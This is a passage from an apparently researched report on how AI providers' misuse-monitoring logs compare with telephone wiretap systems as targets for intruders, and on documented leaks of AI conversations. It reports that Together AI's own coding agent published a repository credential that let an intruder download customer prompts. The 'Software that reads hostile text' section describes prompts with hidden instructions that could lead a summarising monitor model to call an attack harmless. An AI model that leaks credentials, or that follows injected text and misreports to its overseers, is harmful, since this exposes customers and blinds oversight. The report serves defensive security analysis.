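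### Did CALEA cause the breach?

The Wall Street Journal revealed the campaign in October 2024, reporting that the hackers had targeted wiretap systems. Many people concluded that the hackers had got in through access built for the police. Tech Policy Press argued that they had exploited CALEA's backdoors, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether these were the main way in or the main target.

The best official account came from an unnamed senior FBI official who briefed reporters on 3 December 2024. The official confirmed that the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment, the part of a carrier's network that handles wiretaps, but said it was not necessarily their entry point "in all cases". At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the devices around it. The official also said that wiretap requests were only one of several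 targets.

The FBI official did not rule out that the hackers had entered another company through its CALEA system. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers may have been trying to reach FISA programs, judging by the information they targeted. The official declined to say which FISA systems they had accessed, but noted that CALEA systems handle some FISA orders, including those for surveillance of foreign powers' agents. Officials have not said whether the hackers obtained a full list of people under surveillance, as the intruders at Google may have done, or whether they used the wiretapping function or some other method to listen to calls.

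Poor general security better explains how the hackers got in. Biden administration officials thought basic measures would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese", according to The Record. Their examples, which have little to do with wiretaps, were prompt patching, secure configurations, monitoring for unusual behaviour and better protection of administrator accounts.

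CALEA probably made the breach more damaging but didn't make it possible, and the public evidence is too thin to say how much damage it added. Without the law, the carriers would presumably still have had unpatched equipment and an administrator account that could reach 100,000 routers. They would still have kept call records for billing, which the hackers could have stolen. They would also still have received court orders and needed to keep track of them, as Google did with orders to monitor email. But the hackers would not have found a ready-made system for copying a chosen person's calls.

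The critics of built-in access could accept most of this. Abelson and colleagues argued that a wiretap system would attract powerful attackers and be hard to protect, not that intruders would always enter through it. The intrusions at the two companies the FBI described fit that prediction well. Hackers already inside the network went looking for the wiretap equipment, so its security depended on the security of routers and accounts that had nothing to do with wiretapping.

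### The breach of the FBI's surveillance network

In 2026, somebody also broke into the FBI, a route that Aucsmith had thought difficult. The bureau opened an investigation on 17 February after noticing abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, and told Congress in early March. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, identifies the network as the Digital Collection System Network.

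The evidence for this breach is good, because several news organisations read the government's notices to Congress. According to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, senior Justice Department officials classified the breach on 23 March as a "major incident", a legal category that includes breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security.

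The unclassified network held personal information about people under FBI investigation and the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record the numbers of a person's outgoing and incoming calls but not the conversations. The intruders used the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor to get past the FBI's security controls. The FBI therefore depended on an outside company's security, as the customers of Google and the phone companies did.

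Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that the FBI found the breach exposed targets' phone numbers. A number does not always reveal whose it is, but a foreign intelligence service would recognise its own agents' numbers and could use the others to work out who knew whom. There is no public evidence that the intruders obtained recordings of calls.

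The culprit and the location of the affected systems are less certain. Nextgov describes the breach as suspected Chinese activity, but the notice to Congress did not name a culprit, and nobody has publicly tied the breach to Salt Typhoon. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* repeats a Fox News report that the systems were in the Virgin Islands.

The bureau suffered another breach later in the year, this time of the National Crime Information Center, a crime database separate from the surveillance network. Starks (2026), in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*, reports that the FBI's director declined in November to give details. The two breaches make it harder to argue that surveillance records would be safe if the government held them instead of the companies.

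### Advice to use encryption

On 3 December 2024, CISA, the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand published advice for carriers on securing their networks (CISA, 2024). They recommended managing routers and other network devices from an isolated network, which makes it harder for a hacker who breaks into the main network to take control of them. They also recommended turning off an old remote-access feature called Telnet, using stronger passwords and logging blocked traffic.

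Greene advised the public to encrypt text messages and, where possible, calls, saying "Encryption is your friend." If two people encrypt their conversation end to end, a hacker who uses the carrier's wiretap system gets only scrambled text or sound. The carrier may still have records of ordinary calls and of when a phone was online, so encryption would not have prevented every loss described in the joint statement.

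The advice was awkward for the FBI, which had long complained that encryption kept evidence from investigators. On the same call, one of its officials recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that lets a company provide readable content when a court orders it to. The Intercept (2024) reported that security experts thought this could not work. Abelson and colleagues had objected to the same idea in 2015, and could now cite the carriers' wiretap systems as another example of police access that attracted intruders.

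### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

The White House also wanted binding rules for carriers. On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks. It reasoned that if a carrier must ensure that only authorised interception takes place, it must prevent all other interception, whether by a dishonest police officer or a foreign spy.

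The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, using multifactor authentication, limiting each account to the access it needed and patching known flaws. Carriers also had to take these precautions across the whole company, because a hacker could enter through an office computer or a supplier and then move to the surveillance systems. The FBI official had described something similar at two of the victims. The ruling took effect immediately. At the same time, the FCC proposed rules that would have required a wider range of companies to write and carry out plans for managing cybersecurity risks.

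Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC opposed them. By then Brendan Carr, who had dissented from the ruling, chaired the commission. On 20 November 2025 it voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rules. The associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025).

The FCC gave three main legal reasons. Section 105 applies only to interception within a carrier's switching premises, while the ruling had covered entire networks. Courts have understood "interception" to mean capturing a communication as it happens, which excludes taking stored data. The FCC also said it could enforce CALEA only through formal rules adopted after public comment, and it had not gone through that process before issuing the ruling.

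These are reasonable arguments about the wording of a 1994 law, but they also show how little the law protects. Under the FCC's narrower reading, section 105 would not generally require carriers to secure stored call records, which were the first loss the FBI and CISA listed. Section 105 might not cover a file of past surveillance orders either, although section 103 separately requires carriers to protect information about surveillance when they carry out a wiretap.

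The FCC's practical argument is weaker. It called the ruling ineffective for not telling carriers which flaws to fix first and for imposing the same duties on small and large companies. A small rural carrier may face different risks from AT&T, but the FCC itself found that Salt Typhoon had used publicly known flaws, and the ruling stated that failing to patch such flaws would probably breach the law. Limiting what each account can do would also have helped at the company with the 100,000 routers.

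The FCC preferred to rely on cooperation. Carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access to what, look harder for intruders and share more information with the government and each other. Much of the evidence that cooperation was working came from the trade associations that wanted the ruling withdrawn. In a dissent, one commissioner called the decision "a hope and a dream" and argued that nothing in it would prevent the next attack.

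Carriers still have some security duties after the reversal. Public companies must disclose serious breaches to investors, and many carriers are subject to state laws on protecting customer data. Carriers must also maintain the wiretapping functions that CALEA requires.

On 24 September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a softer replacement, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. A working group of carriers, suppliers and security experts would help develop best practices, and companies could choose to seek certification (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, notes that the certification would be independent, which would be an improvement on relying on the carriers' own accounts. But a carrier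 with poor security could decline to take part. Neuberger had concluded in December 2024 that voluntary measures were inadequate against Chinese hackers.

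## How far the telephone record applies to AI services

The intruders in Athens and in the American phone networks targeted systems that copy the calls of people named in a court order. Misuse monitoring is meant to find people nobody has named yet, which leads to several of the differences below.

| Feature | Wiretapping in a phone network | Misuse monitoring in an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Why it exists | The law requires it in the US and many other countries | Mostly the company's choice |
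| Whose communications | Subscribers named in an order | Nearly every user |
| What it captures | Calls as they happen | Prompts and responses, often stored for weeks, or up to two years after a flag |
| The company's ordinary access | Carries most calls in readable form but has no need to understand them | Has to read the text to answer it |
| The machines | Switches across the whole network, under US requirements from 1994 | Newer software that changes often, at a few providers and their cloud partners |
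| Who audits | Regulators, though CALEA does not require regular security tests | Auditors the company hires, and a few large customers |
| What an intruder gains | Future calls of chosen people, and possibly a list of targets | Past conversations of many people, and a list of suspects |

### Where AI monitoring is more exposed

Section 103 of the U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) requires a carrier to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications "to the exclusion of any other communications". Under section 105, a carrier employee must act before a tap can start. In AI services, by contrast, safety classifiers run automatically on nearly all traffic, and the default API log keeps customers' text whether or not anyone suspects them of anything.

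A carrier must be able to tap any of its subscribers, so this contrast is smaller than it looks. But the Athens intruders had to enter each phone number they wanted to tap, and they tapped only about 100 people. Someone who copied a month of an AI provider's logs would also get the conversations of customers they had never heard of.

Matt Blaze, who helped write both of the critics' papers on built-in access, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that wiretapping functions should be off by default. He complained that carriers leave them on "even in facilities where no wiretaps are active" (quoted in Muffett, 2025, *Matt Blaze*). An AI provider that kept its misuse monitoring off by default could not look for unknown attackers.

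The advice might not achieve much in phone networks either. In a comment on *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025), a reader named Clive Robinson objected that turning something off in software is never like cutting a wire, because the hook for copying calls is still there. The dormant program on Vodafone's switches is a good example.

A wiretap normally captures only what people say after it starts, so an intruder has to decide in advance whom to listen to. Salt Typhoon seems to have used call records to choose its targets. An intruder with a store of text could instead search for the name of a company or a weapon and then find out who had asked about it. How easy this is would depend partly on the search tools available. Microsoft's rule that reviewers look up text by request identifier would hinder a thief who took over a reviewer's account, but not one who copied the whole database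 and could decrypt it.

Flags make the text more dangerous by sorting people in advance. The surveillance orders at Google also amounted to a list of suspects, but judges had issued those orders, whereas a classifier flags people on much weaker grounds. In the example of reworded requests, the three-flag rule caught 88% of attackers and 0.2% of ordinary users. If 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, the list will contain about 88 attackers and 2,000 ordinary users, so about 96% of the people on it will be innocent. These errors might not matter to a blackmailer, and they would not matter much to a foreign intelligence service, because it could look up its own operators' accounts.

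The most important difference is probably that an AI provider has to read the text. CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a message only if the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it. If the police tapped the chemist's broadband connection, they would get scrambled text, because her messages are encrypted on their way to the service. They would have to go to her employer or OpenAI for a readable version.

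In 2024, American officials recommended encrypted calls, which people could use to keep hackers in the phone network from listening. Chatbot users ordinarily have no equivalent protection unless they run a model on their own device. De Mello Barreto also mentions techniques for computing on text while it stays encrypted, but says companies are still working on them.

### Where it is less exposed

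An AI provider can shorten its monitoring log by changing its own policy, or keep no log for some customers. Phone companies have less freedom with call records because they need them for billing. An AI provider can charge for the amount of text it processes without keeping the text.

An AI provider can also change the design of its monitoring quickly. Blaze testified that CALEA's requirements had changed little in three decades, while the networks that implement them had changed radically and given intruders many more ways in. Muffett quotes him as calling wiretap interfaces in "every switch serving every customer" an open invitation to foreign adversaries. By contrast, Anthropic announced an exception to its retention rule 12 weeks after introducing the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal, but the exception was temporary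 and applied only to eligible customers.

This speed helps only if the company uses it well. Anthropic loosened its promises about reviewers just as quickly, and a single setting turned off its contractors' biology classifiers. A phone company's wiretap system is harder to improve but also harder to change by accident.

AI services are less centralised than they seem, too. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 through its own services and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the retained text stays with the cloud company. OpenAI uses another company, Cloudflare, to decrypt incoming API requests that customers direct to its American or European addresses. Each of these companies is another place where an intruder might find readable text. AI services still have far fewer places to secure than a national telephone network, and engineers can update many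 of them together.

AI providers generally do not have to build a standard interface for outside agencies. The U.S. Congress exempted "information services" from CALEA's technical requirements, and defined them to include services for generating, storing, transforming or processing information. A chatbot appears to fit this definition well. The FCC extended the law to broadband under a clause that covers replacements for local telephone service, and ChatGPT does not appear to be such a replacement.

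Investigators therefore ask the company for data it already has. Stanford CIS examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security agent sought ChatGPT data under the Stored Communications Act, a law on access to stored messages and account records. An employee can question such a demand before handing anything over. Intruders also can't learn from a published standard where each AI company keeps its tap, as they can with phone companies. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring a common system, and some existing proposals would make providers keep certain records.

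Finally, misuse monitoring catches some intruders. The wiretapping software in Athens did not help detect the people who abused it, but Anthropic has found attackers using stolen customer accounts by comparing their requests over time. This only works against intruders who send requests to the model. Someone could take over an administrator's account, as Salt Typhoon did with an account that controlled routers, and copy the logs without typing a prompt. The provider would need ordinary network security to catch that person, which does not require keeping any conversations.

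Neither the telephone industry nor the AI industry gets enough independent inspection. Blaze asked Congress to add rigorous, continuing security tests to CALEA. A US government board was investigating Salt Typhoon, but the board was disbanded in January 2025, leaving the future of the government's review uncertain, according to Nextgov's *Salt Typhoon hacks ‘a wake up call’ to secure telecom services* (2025).

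OpenAI says independent auditors validate its security testing and monitoring. This is useful, but a general security audit may not cover what the safety classifiers flag or how often reviewers open innocent people's chats. Large customers have more influence. Eight members of a banking security group worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the text. Ordinary chatbot users, like ordinary phone subscribers, can't negotiate such terms.

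### What monitoring adds to the existing risk

If a service did no monitoring, an intruder could still copy conversations as the model processed them, or steal the text that many services store for their users' convenience.

OpenAI lists how long each API service keeps text for monitoring and how long it keeps text for the customer's own use, so readers can calculate how much longer the text exists because of monitoring. For example, a 30-day monitoring log would add 20 days if the service already stored the text for 10 days, but no time if the service stored it for a year.

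| OpenAI API service | Kept for monitoring | Kept for the customer's use | Extra time due to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing audio | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Embeddings (turning text into numbers, often for search) | Up to 30 days | Nothing | Up to 30 days |
| Responses, with default storage | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days | None |
| Uploaded files | Up to 30 days | Until deleted | None, unless the customer deletes the file within 30 days |

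These figures understate the added risk somewhat. The second copy may sit in a different system, under different staff, so an intruder might reach one copy and not the other. The second copy also includes classifier scores. Even so, a customer worried about stolen documents should check the file storage before the monitoring log, because the files may have been there for years.

### Four kinds of customer

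Suppose a consumer has two years of saved chats in a Claude account. Almost all of that text would exist without misuse monitoring. If the user lets Anthropic train on the chats, the company may also keep a de-identified version for up to five years, for reasons unrelated to monitoring. That is longer than the two years it may keep flagged text.

Monitoring adds more risk for someone who deletes every chat the same day. Anthropic removes an ordinary deleted chat within 30 days but may keep a flagged one for about two years. Flagged chats may therefore be nearly all the text an intruder could steal from that user, and they are probably the ones the user would least want a stranger to read.

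**An API customer with default logging.** If the chemist's employer uses OpenAI's older chat service, OpenAI generally stores nothing for the employer's own use, apart from some temporary data. Almost all the text OpenAI stores is then in the monitoring log, which keeps it for up to 30 days. The employer's research assistant may also save the conversations, but an intruder would have to break into the employer's systems to get those. If the employer uses the newer Responses service with default storage, monitoring creates a second copy of the text but doesn't extend how long OpenAI holds it.

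For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), monitoring usually adds very little to the data OpenAI stores. OpenAI may still keep some data for reasons other than monitoring. It may store encrypted data calculated from a prompt for up to 24 hours, on the machines that run the model, to avoid repeating the work. Features outside the ZDR agreement, such as file storage, can also keep text.

Monitoring mainly adds whatever the provider may still keep after a conversation is flagged. A law firm with zero data retention (ZDR) might therefore have only a handful of conversations in Anthropic's storage, most of them kept because a classifier flagged them by mistake.

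**A ZDR customer required to accept retention.** Monitoring adds the most in this case, because it alone takes the customer from almost no stored text to at least 30 days of it. An ordinary API customer may have just as many days of text stored, but organisations that negotiated ZDR usually did so because their text is unusually sensitive. Their staff may also be used to sending documents they would never have put in a service that kept them.

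The requirement can also affect models other than the one that prompted it. On Microsoft's cloud, the retention setting applies to a whole subscription, so Anthropic tells customers with ZDR to create a separate subscription for these models. A customer that turned on retention in its existing subscription might also start storing text that it sends to older models.

OpenAI's terms give such customers two options, which add different amounts of stored data. One keeps only flagged text. The other keeps encrypted logs, and for at least one service OpenAI says these logs hold flagged content and a sample of other requests. The size of the sample matters a great deal, because a government or intruder would gain much less from 1% of a bank's traffic than from all of it.

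Storing data with the customer reduces the extra data the provider holds but creates a new store at the customer. OpenAI's documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as a setting and refers to a technical white paper, so some version of the promised paper apparently exists, at least for customers.

The retention requirement is therefore hardest to justify for customers who had ZDR. It might still be worthwhile if thieves often use these customers' keys, but Anthropic has not published a count of such cases. Anthropic sensibly limits the requirement to the most capable models. Letting customers hold the text is also sensible if they can protect it.

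### Which lessons carry over

The telephone cases are good evidence that powerful intruders look for surveillance systems once inside a network. *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) explains that the technology cannot distinguish good users from bad ones. A reviewer's account at an AI company has the same weakness. As with the carriers, the security of the monitoring log will also depend on office computers, suppliers and administrator accounts that have nothing to do with monitoring.

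Telecom Italia's experience with insiders applies almost unchanged to AI companies, which need someone outside the reviewers' chain of command to check which conversations the reviewers open. Given the Athens case, that person should not rely on the monitored system for an accurate list of those conversations.

Vodafone's unused wiretapping program also suggests that companies should not keep a capability before anyone needs it. For an AI provider, that means deciding what each month of stored text is for and deleting the text when that purpose ends.

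The difficulty of removing a wiretap function from a national network applies much less to AI services, and the advice to encrypt everything end to end does not apply to ordinary AI services at all.

On balance, the telephone record supports keeping monitoring logs small and closely watched. It gives weaker support for abolishing them, because AI monitoring sometimes helps its owners catch intruders, which the wiretap systems did not do.

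Several kinds of evidence would change this judgement. If intruders broke into an AI provider and targeted its flagged accounts first, much as some of the American intruders moved on to the wiretap systems, that would be a strong argument for deleting the logs. A legal requirement for a standard access system would make the comparison with CALEA much closer. To support keeping the logs, providers could publish how many attacks on ZDR customers they found only because they had kept the text, and how many of those a counter of flags or the customer's own logs would have caught. Independent testers could also try to steal planted conversations from a monitoring log and check whether the provider deletes them on time.

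## How stored conversations and monitoring tools have been breached

AI services now have a short record of breaches of their own. Nobody appears to have publicly documented the theft of an abuse-monitoring log from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Conversations leaked elsewhere came mostly from ordinary chat storage, engineers' logs, test data and live traffic. The clearest exception is MiniMax, a Chinese AI company whose security monitoring copied private links out of customers' prompts.

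### Databases left open

When DeepSeek's chatbot became famous in January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked which of the Chinese company's systems they could reach over the internet. Within minutes, they found a database with no password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not say how many people were affected, and it is unclear whether anyone else had copied the data before the database was closed.

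Engineers keep logs like these to run a service and find faults. As with an abuse-monitoring log, they hold an extra copy of the text outside the user's chat history, so deleting a chat may not remove that copy.

A much larger exposure came from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the developer had misconfigured Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, so almost anyone could register as an authorised user of the app's database. An independent researcher who goes by Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including questions about suicide and making methamphetamine. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the developer fixed the problem within hours of hearing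 about it. Harry also scanned 200 iPhone apps for similar mistakes and found them in 103.

Monitoring played no part in the leak, although a safety classifier would probably have flagged some of those messages. Zero data retention (ZDR) at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented it, because the app kept its own copies.

This still appears to be the largest known exposure of AI conversations by number of people. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found 22.7 terabytes of files that the AI platform 302.ai had left in open storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. Some smaller leaks were at least as troubling. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* describes a web portal where anyone with a Gmail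 account could read children's conversations with their Bondu toys.

### Suppliers and test data

The best-known breach affecting OpenAI's customers exposed personal details but no conversations. It occurred at Mixpanel, an outside company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had got into its systems and exported a dataset, and it gave OpenAI a copy on 25 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers among the data. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel but did not say how many people were affected. In December, it clarified that the attacker had also obtained data on a limited number of ChatGPT users.

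This data could help someone write a convincing fake email from OpenAI. It could also help anyone who stole conversations labelled only by account identifier work out who wrote them.

Together AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, lost customers' prompts to an intruder. To test software, it had collected samples of customers' requests, mainly on four days in June and July 2026, and stored them in a private online repository. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for the repository, which the intruder used to download the samples. Together AI's *Security event* describes them as a subset of the prompts from those months. The company had a legitimate reason to collect the samples, but doing so created a second copy protected by a separate credential.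 An AI company that copies flagged conversations to improve its classifiers takes a similar risk.

Customers may not know which suppliers hold their text. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second security incident at Fireworks AI, another company that runs models for others, exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app.

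### Prompts stolen in transit

The strongest evidence about live traffic comes from an experiment by the security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company planted fake secrets in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique link and credentials, including Amazon cloud keys for empty accounts. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these keys, so any attempt to log in with one showed that someone had read the prompt containing it.

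Dragos found attackers stealing data from three providers, none of which had noticed. In the largest theft, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the attacker took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October 2026. The attacker even had keys from requests that the provider turned away without passing them to a model, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, a shorter retention period would not have protected those requests.

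At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) repeats Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Alternatively, the providers may have stored the text despite the setting. A stolen key shows that someone read the prompt, but not whether they took it from memory or from a log that should not have existed.

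Dragos sent many of its prompts through intermediaries. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to a pool of outside providers, responded by dropping three of those providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company also withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), some only as a precaution. The researchers found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Dragos and OpenRouter each referred to three providers but have not named them, so they may not mean the same three.

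On 8 November 2026, an intruder executed code on a server at NEAR AI, which sells private access to AI models, by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the software that ran the models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including some in the company's confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved chat histories from 18 AI agents on an older system. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened the stored conversations from its discontinued chat service.

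### A security monitor that opened private links

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab was opening the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "no data collection". Dragos's report did not name the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that had exposed data from users who had opted out of storage.

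*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises an explanation that MiniMax published on 24 November. The company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax turned this function off on the forwarding routes it had identified and deleted the links. It said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had otherwise reached outsiders.

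Some services show a document to anyone who has its link, so a private link can be as sensitive as a password. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to the affected models as exposed.

People may have seen these links too. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that this person had the whole prompt. But if the lab was MiniMax, an employee investigating the complaint could have found the full link in the security logs, which would fit the company's account.

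The MiniMax incident is the most relevant one for judging AI monitoring because a program that read prompts for security reasons created a record of text from customers who had asked the company to keep nothing. The program may not have been looking for misuse by customers, and there is no evidence that anyone stole the logs.

| Incident | Cause | Where the data came from | People affected | Who found it |
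|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database without a password | Engineers' logs | Unknown | Wiz |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Intrusion | Supplier's website analytics | OpenAI gave no number | Mixpanel |
| Chat & Ask AI, reported January 2026 | Database misconfiguration | Ordinary chat storage | More than 25 million | Independent researcher |
| Together AI, June–July 2026 | Published credential | Samples kept for testing | Unclear | Unclear |
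| 302.ai, October 2026 | Open storage | Stored files and chats | Unclear | Cybernews |
| Three unnamed providers, July–November 2026 | Intrusion | Live traffic in at least one case, probably | Unknown | Dragos |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | Flaw in model-serving software | Account data, agents' chats and possibly live traffic | About 100 users, plus the users of 18 agents | NEAR AI |
| MiniMax, November 2026 | Monitoring software that stored and opened links | Security logs | Unknown | Dragos |

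These incidents are good evidence that AI companies often lose control of text, but weaker evidence about the largest providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably have far more security staff than the maker of a chat app. But researchers can find an open database much more easily than they can find a careful spy inside a private network, and the three providers in the Dragos study did not notice their own intruders. The lack of a known theft from a large provider's monitoring log is therefore only mildly reassuring.

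### Reviewers, contractors and resellers

Some insiders can read conversations without breaking in. The closest precedent for a dishonest reviewer is the case of two former Twitter employees whom American prosecutors charged with spying for Saudi Arabia. A jury convicted one of them in 2022. Prosecutors said the other, an engineer, had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of Saudi dissidents. A spy who reviewed conversations for an AI company would also have a good excuse for opening sensitive ones.

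There appears to be no public case of a misuse reviewer at a large AI company stealing conversations. But Dragos caught people abusing similar access at a marketplace where individuals resell AI models. Some sellers offered the lowest price, turned on request logging and read what customers sent. One person in France manually tried to log in to Dragos's servers with passwords from two prompts.

Contractors' access is harder to control because another company hires and supervises them. Providers can limit the damage by giving contractors individual cases without names, rather than a search tool that covers all customers. They can also limit what they share with a supplier that stores alerts or analyses logs, since it may need to know that an account triggered a warning but not need the conversation.

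### Software that reads hostile text

Monitoring software has to process text written by the people it is meant to catch. An attacker can write a prompt knowing that a classifier will process it and that a summarising model or a reviewer might too. If the text contains hidden instructions, a model that summarises an account's activity might follow them and describe an attack as harmless. Ordinary programming flaws are also a risk. At NEAR AI, a flaw in the software that served the models gave the intruder a way into other parts of the company's infrastructure. Providers run AI classifiers on software of the same general kind.

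In a simpler example, MiniMax's systems opened links in customers' prompts, so customers could make those systems contact an address of their choice. Dragos used this to detect the monitoring, and a malicious customer could use it to learn when a security system was examining a prompt.

The usual precaution is to give such software as few permissions as possible. A classifier that can only return a score does less harm when it fails than one that can open links, search other customers' conversations or close accounts.

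### When a thief's requests count against the victim

When an API key is stolen, its owner can come under suspicion. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has responded to cases in which attackers took accidentally exposed credentials and within minutes added them to a "transfer station", a service that resells access to AI models. In some cases, the owners faced nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped the theft.

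The provider would see these requests under the owner's name. If one of the resellers' customers asked for help with malware, the flag would go on the owner's record and could stay there for years. A government or thief who later obtained the list of flagged accounts might not learn that someone else had used the key.

Stolen prompts can lead to this kind of abuse. The attackers in the Dragos study tested some of the Amazon keys within hours and tried to use them to enable AI models in the victims' cloud accounts. A company that pasted a working key into a chatbot could have a stranger's misuse on its record. Keeping the text may help the victim prove what happened, but this is useful only if the provider also corrects the flag. The provider could mark the period of the theft on the account and exclude requests made during it from any later decision.

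### Forged emergency requests

Criminals can also obtain user data by posing as the police. American law lets a company disclose a user's data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Fake requests can be hard to detect because the company has to decide quickly, and a request sent from a hijacked police email account comes from a genuine police address.

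Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had responded to forged requests in mid-2021 by giving hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Discord acknowledged that it had also complied with a forged request. The FBI warned companies in November 2024 that criminals were using compromised government email accounts to send such requests. In September 2025, Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account in its portal for police requests, but said the person had made no requests and obtained no data.

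OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* directs government agencies to a portal run by Kodex, a company founded by a former FBI agent. A portal like this can check officers' identities before they send anything and detect when one account sends suspicious requests to several companies. Kodex's founder told the security journalist Brian Krebs in late 2024 that about 30% of the emergency requests Kodex had handled over the previous year had failed a second check. Some of these may have been genuine requests with mistakes, but the figure suggests that a police email address is not enough to verify a request.

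Kodex's portal went offline in October 2025. The company said attackers had tricked Amazon, its domain registrar, into freezing its web address. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone stole data from Kodex. A more likely danger is that someone takes over the account of an officer whom Kodex has already approved.

OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about one a week. With so few, its staff could verify each one by phoning the agency on a number they had found independently. A forged request that succeeded would usually expose one person rather than millions, but a consumer's saved chats might go back years. Encryption that the provider can undo would not stop a forged request, because the provider's staff would decrypt the data for the criminal.

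### How much an intruder could copy

If a provider handles one million requests a day and keeps them for 30 days, an intruder would find 30 million records on arrival. An intruder who stayed for 180 days and kept copying would collect 210 million records, the original 30 million plus one million for each day.

Suppose also that the provider flags 0.1% of requests, or 1,000 a day, and keeps them for two years. After two years, the flagged store would hold 730,000 of the most sensitive conversations and be only about 2% of the size of the ordinary log. If an average exchange took up 5 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words, the flagged store would take up less than 4 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The 210 million records would take up about a terabyte, and someone would be more likely to notice an intruder copying that much.

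If all customers had zero data retention (ZDR), the backlog of 30 million records would disappear, but the intruder might still be able to tap live traffic. Over 180 days, that would yield 180 million records, only 14% fewer than the 210 million with the backlog. An intrusion of that length is realistic, since officials estimate that Salt Typhoon's campaign lasted at least a year.

However, the October attacker in the Dragos study seems to have copied traffic only in short bursts. If an intruder tapped this provider's traffic for six hours in total, ZDR would reduce the number of stolen records from about 30 million to 250,000.

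If the provider keeps flagged text from zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, as Anthropic may, an intruder with access for one afternoon could still take all 730,000 flagged conversations. Cutting their retention from two years to 90 days would reduce that number to 90,000, and the provider could keep individual conversations longer while an investigation was open.

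## How governments obtain AI conversations

A government can usually get AI conversations by ordering the company to hand them over. In the United States, the legal standard investigators must meet depends on the type of data and on whether they are investigating a crime or gathering foreign intelligence.

### What American investigators need

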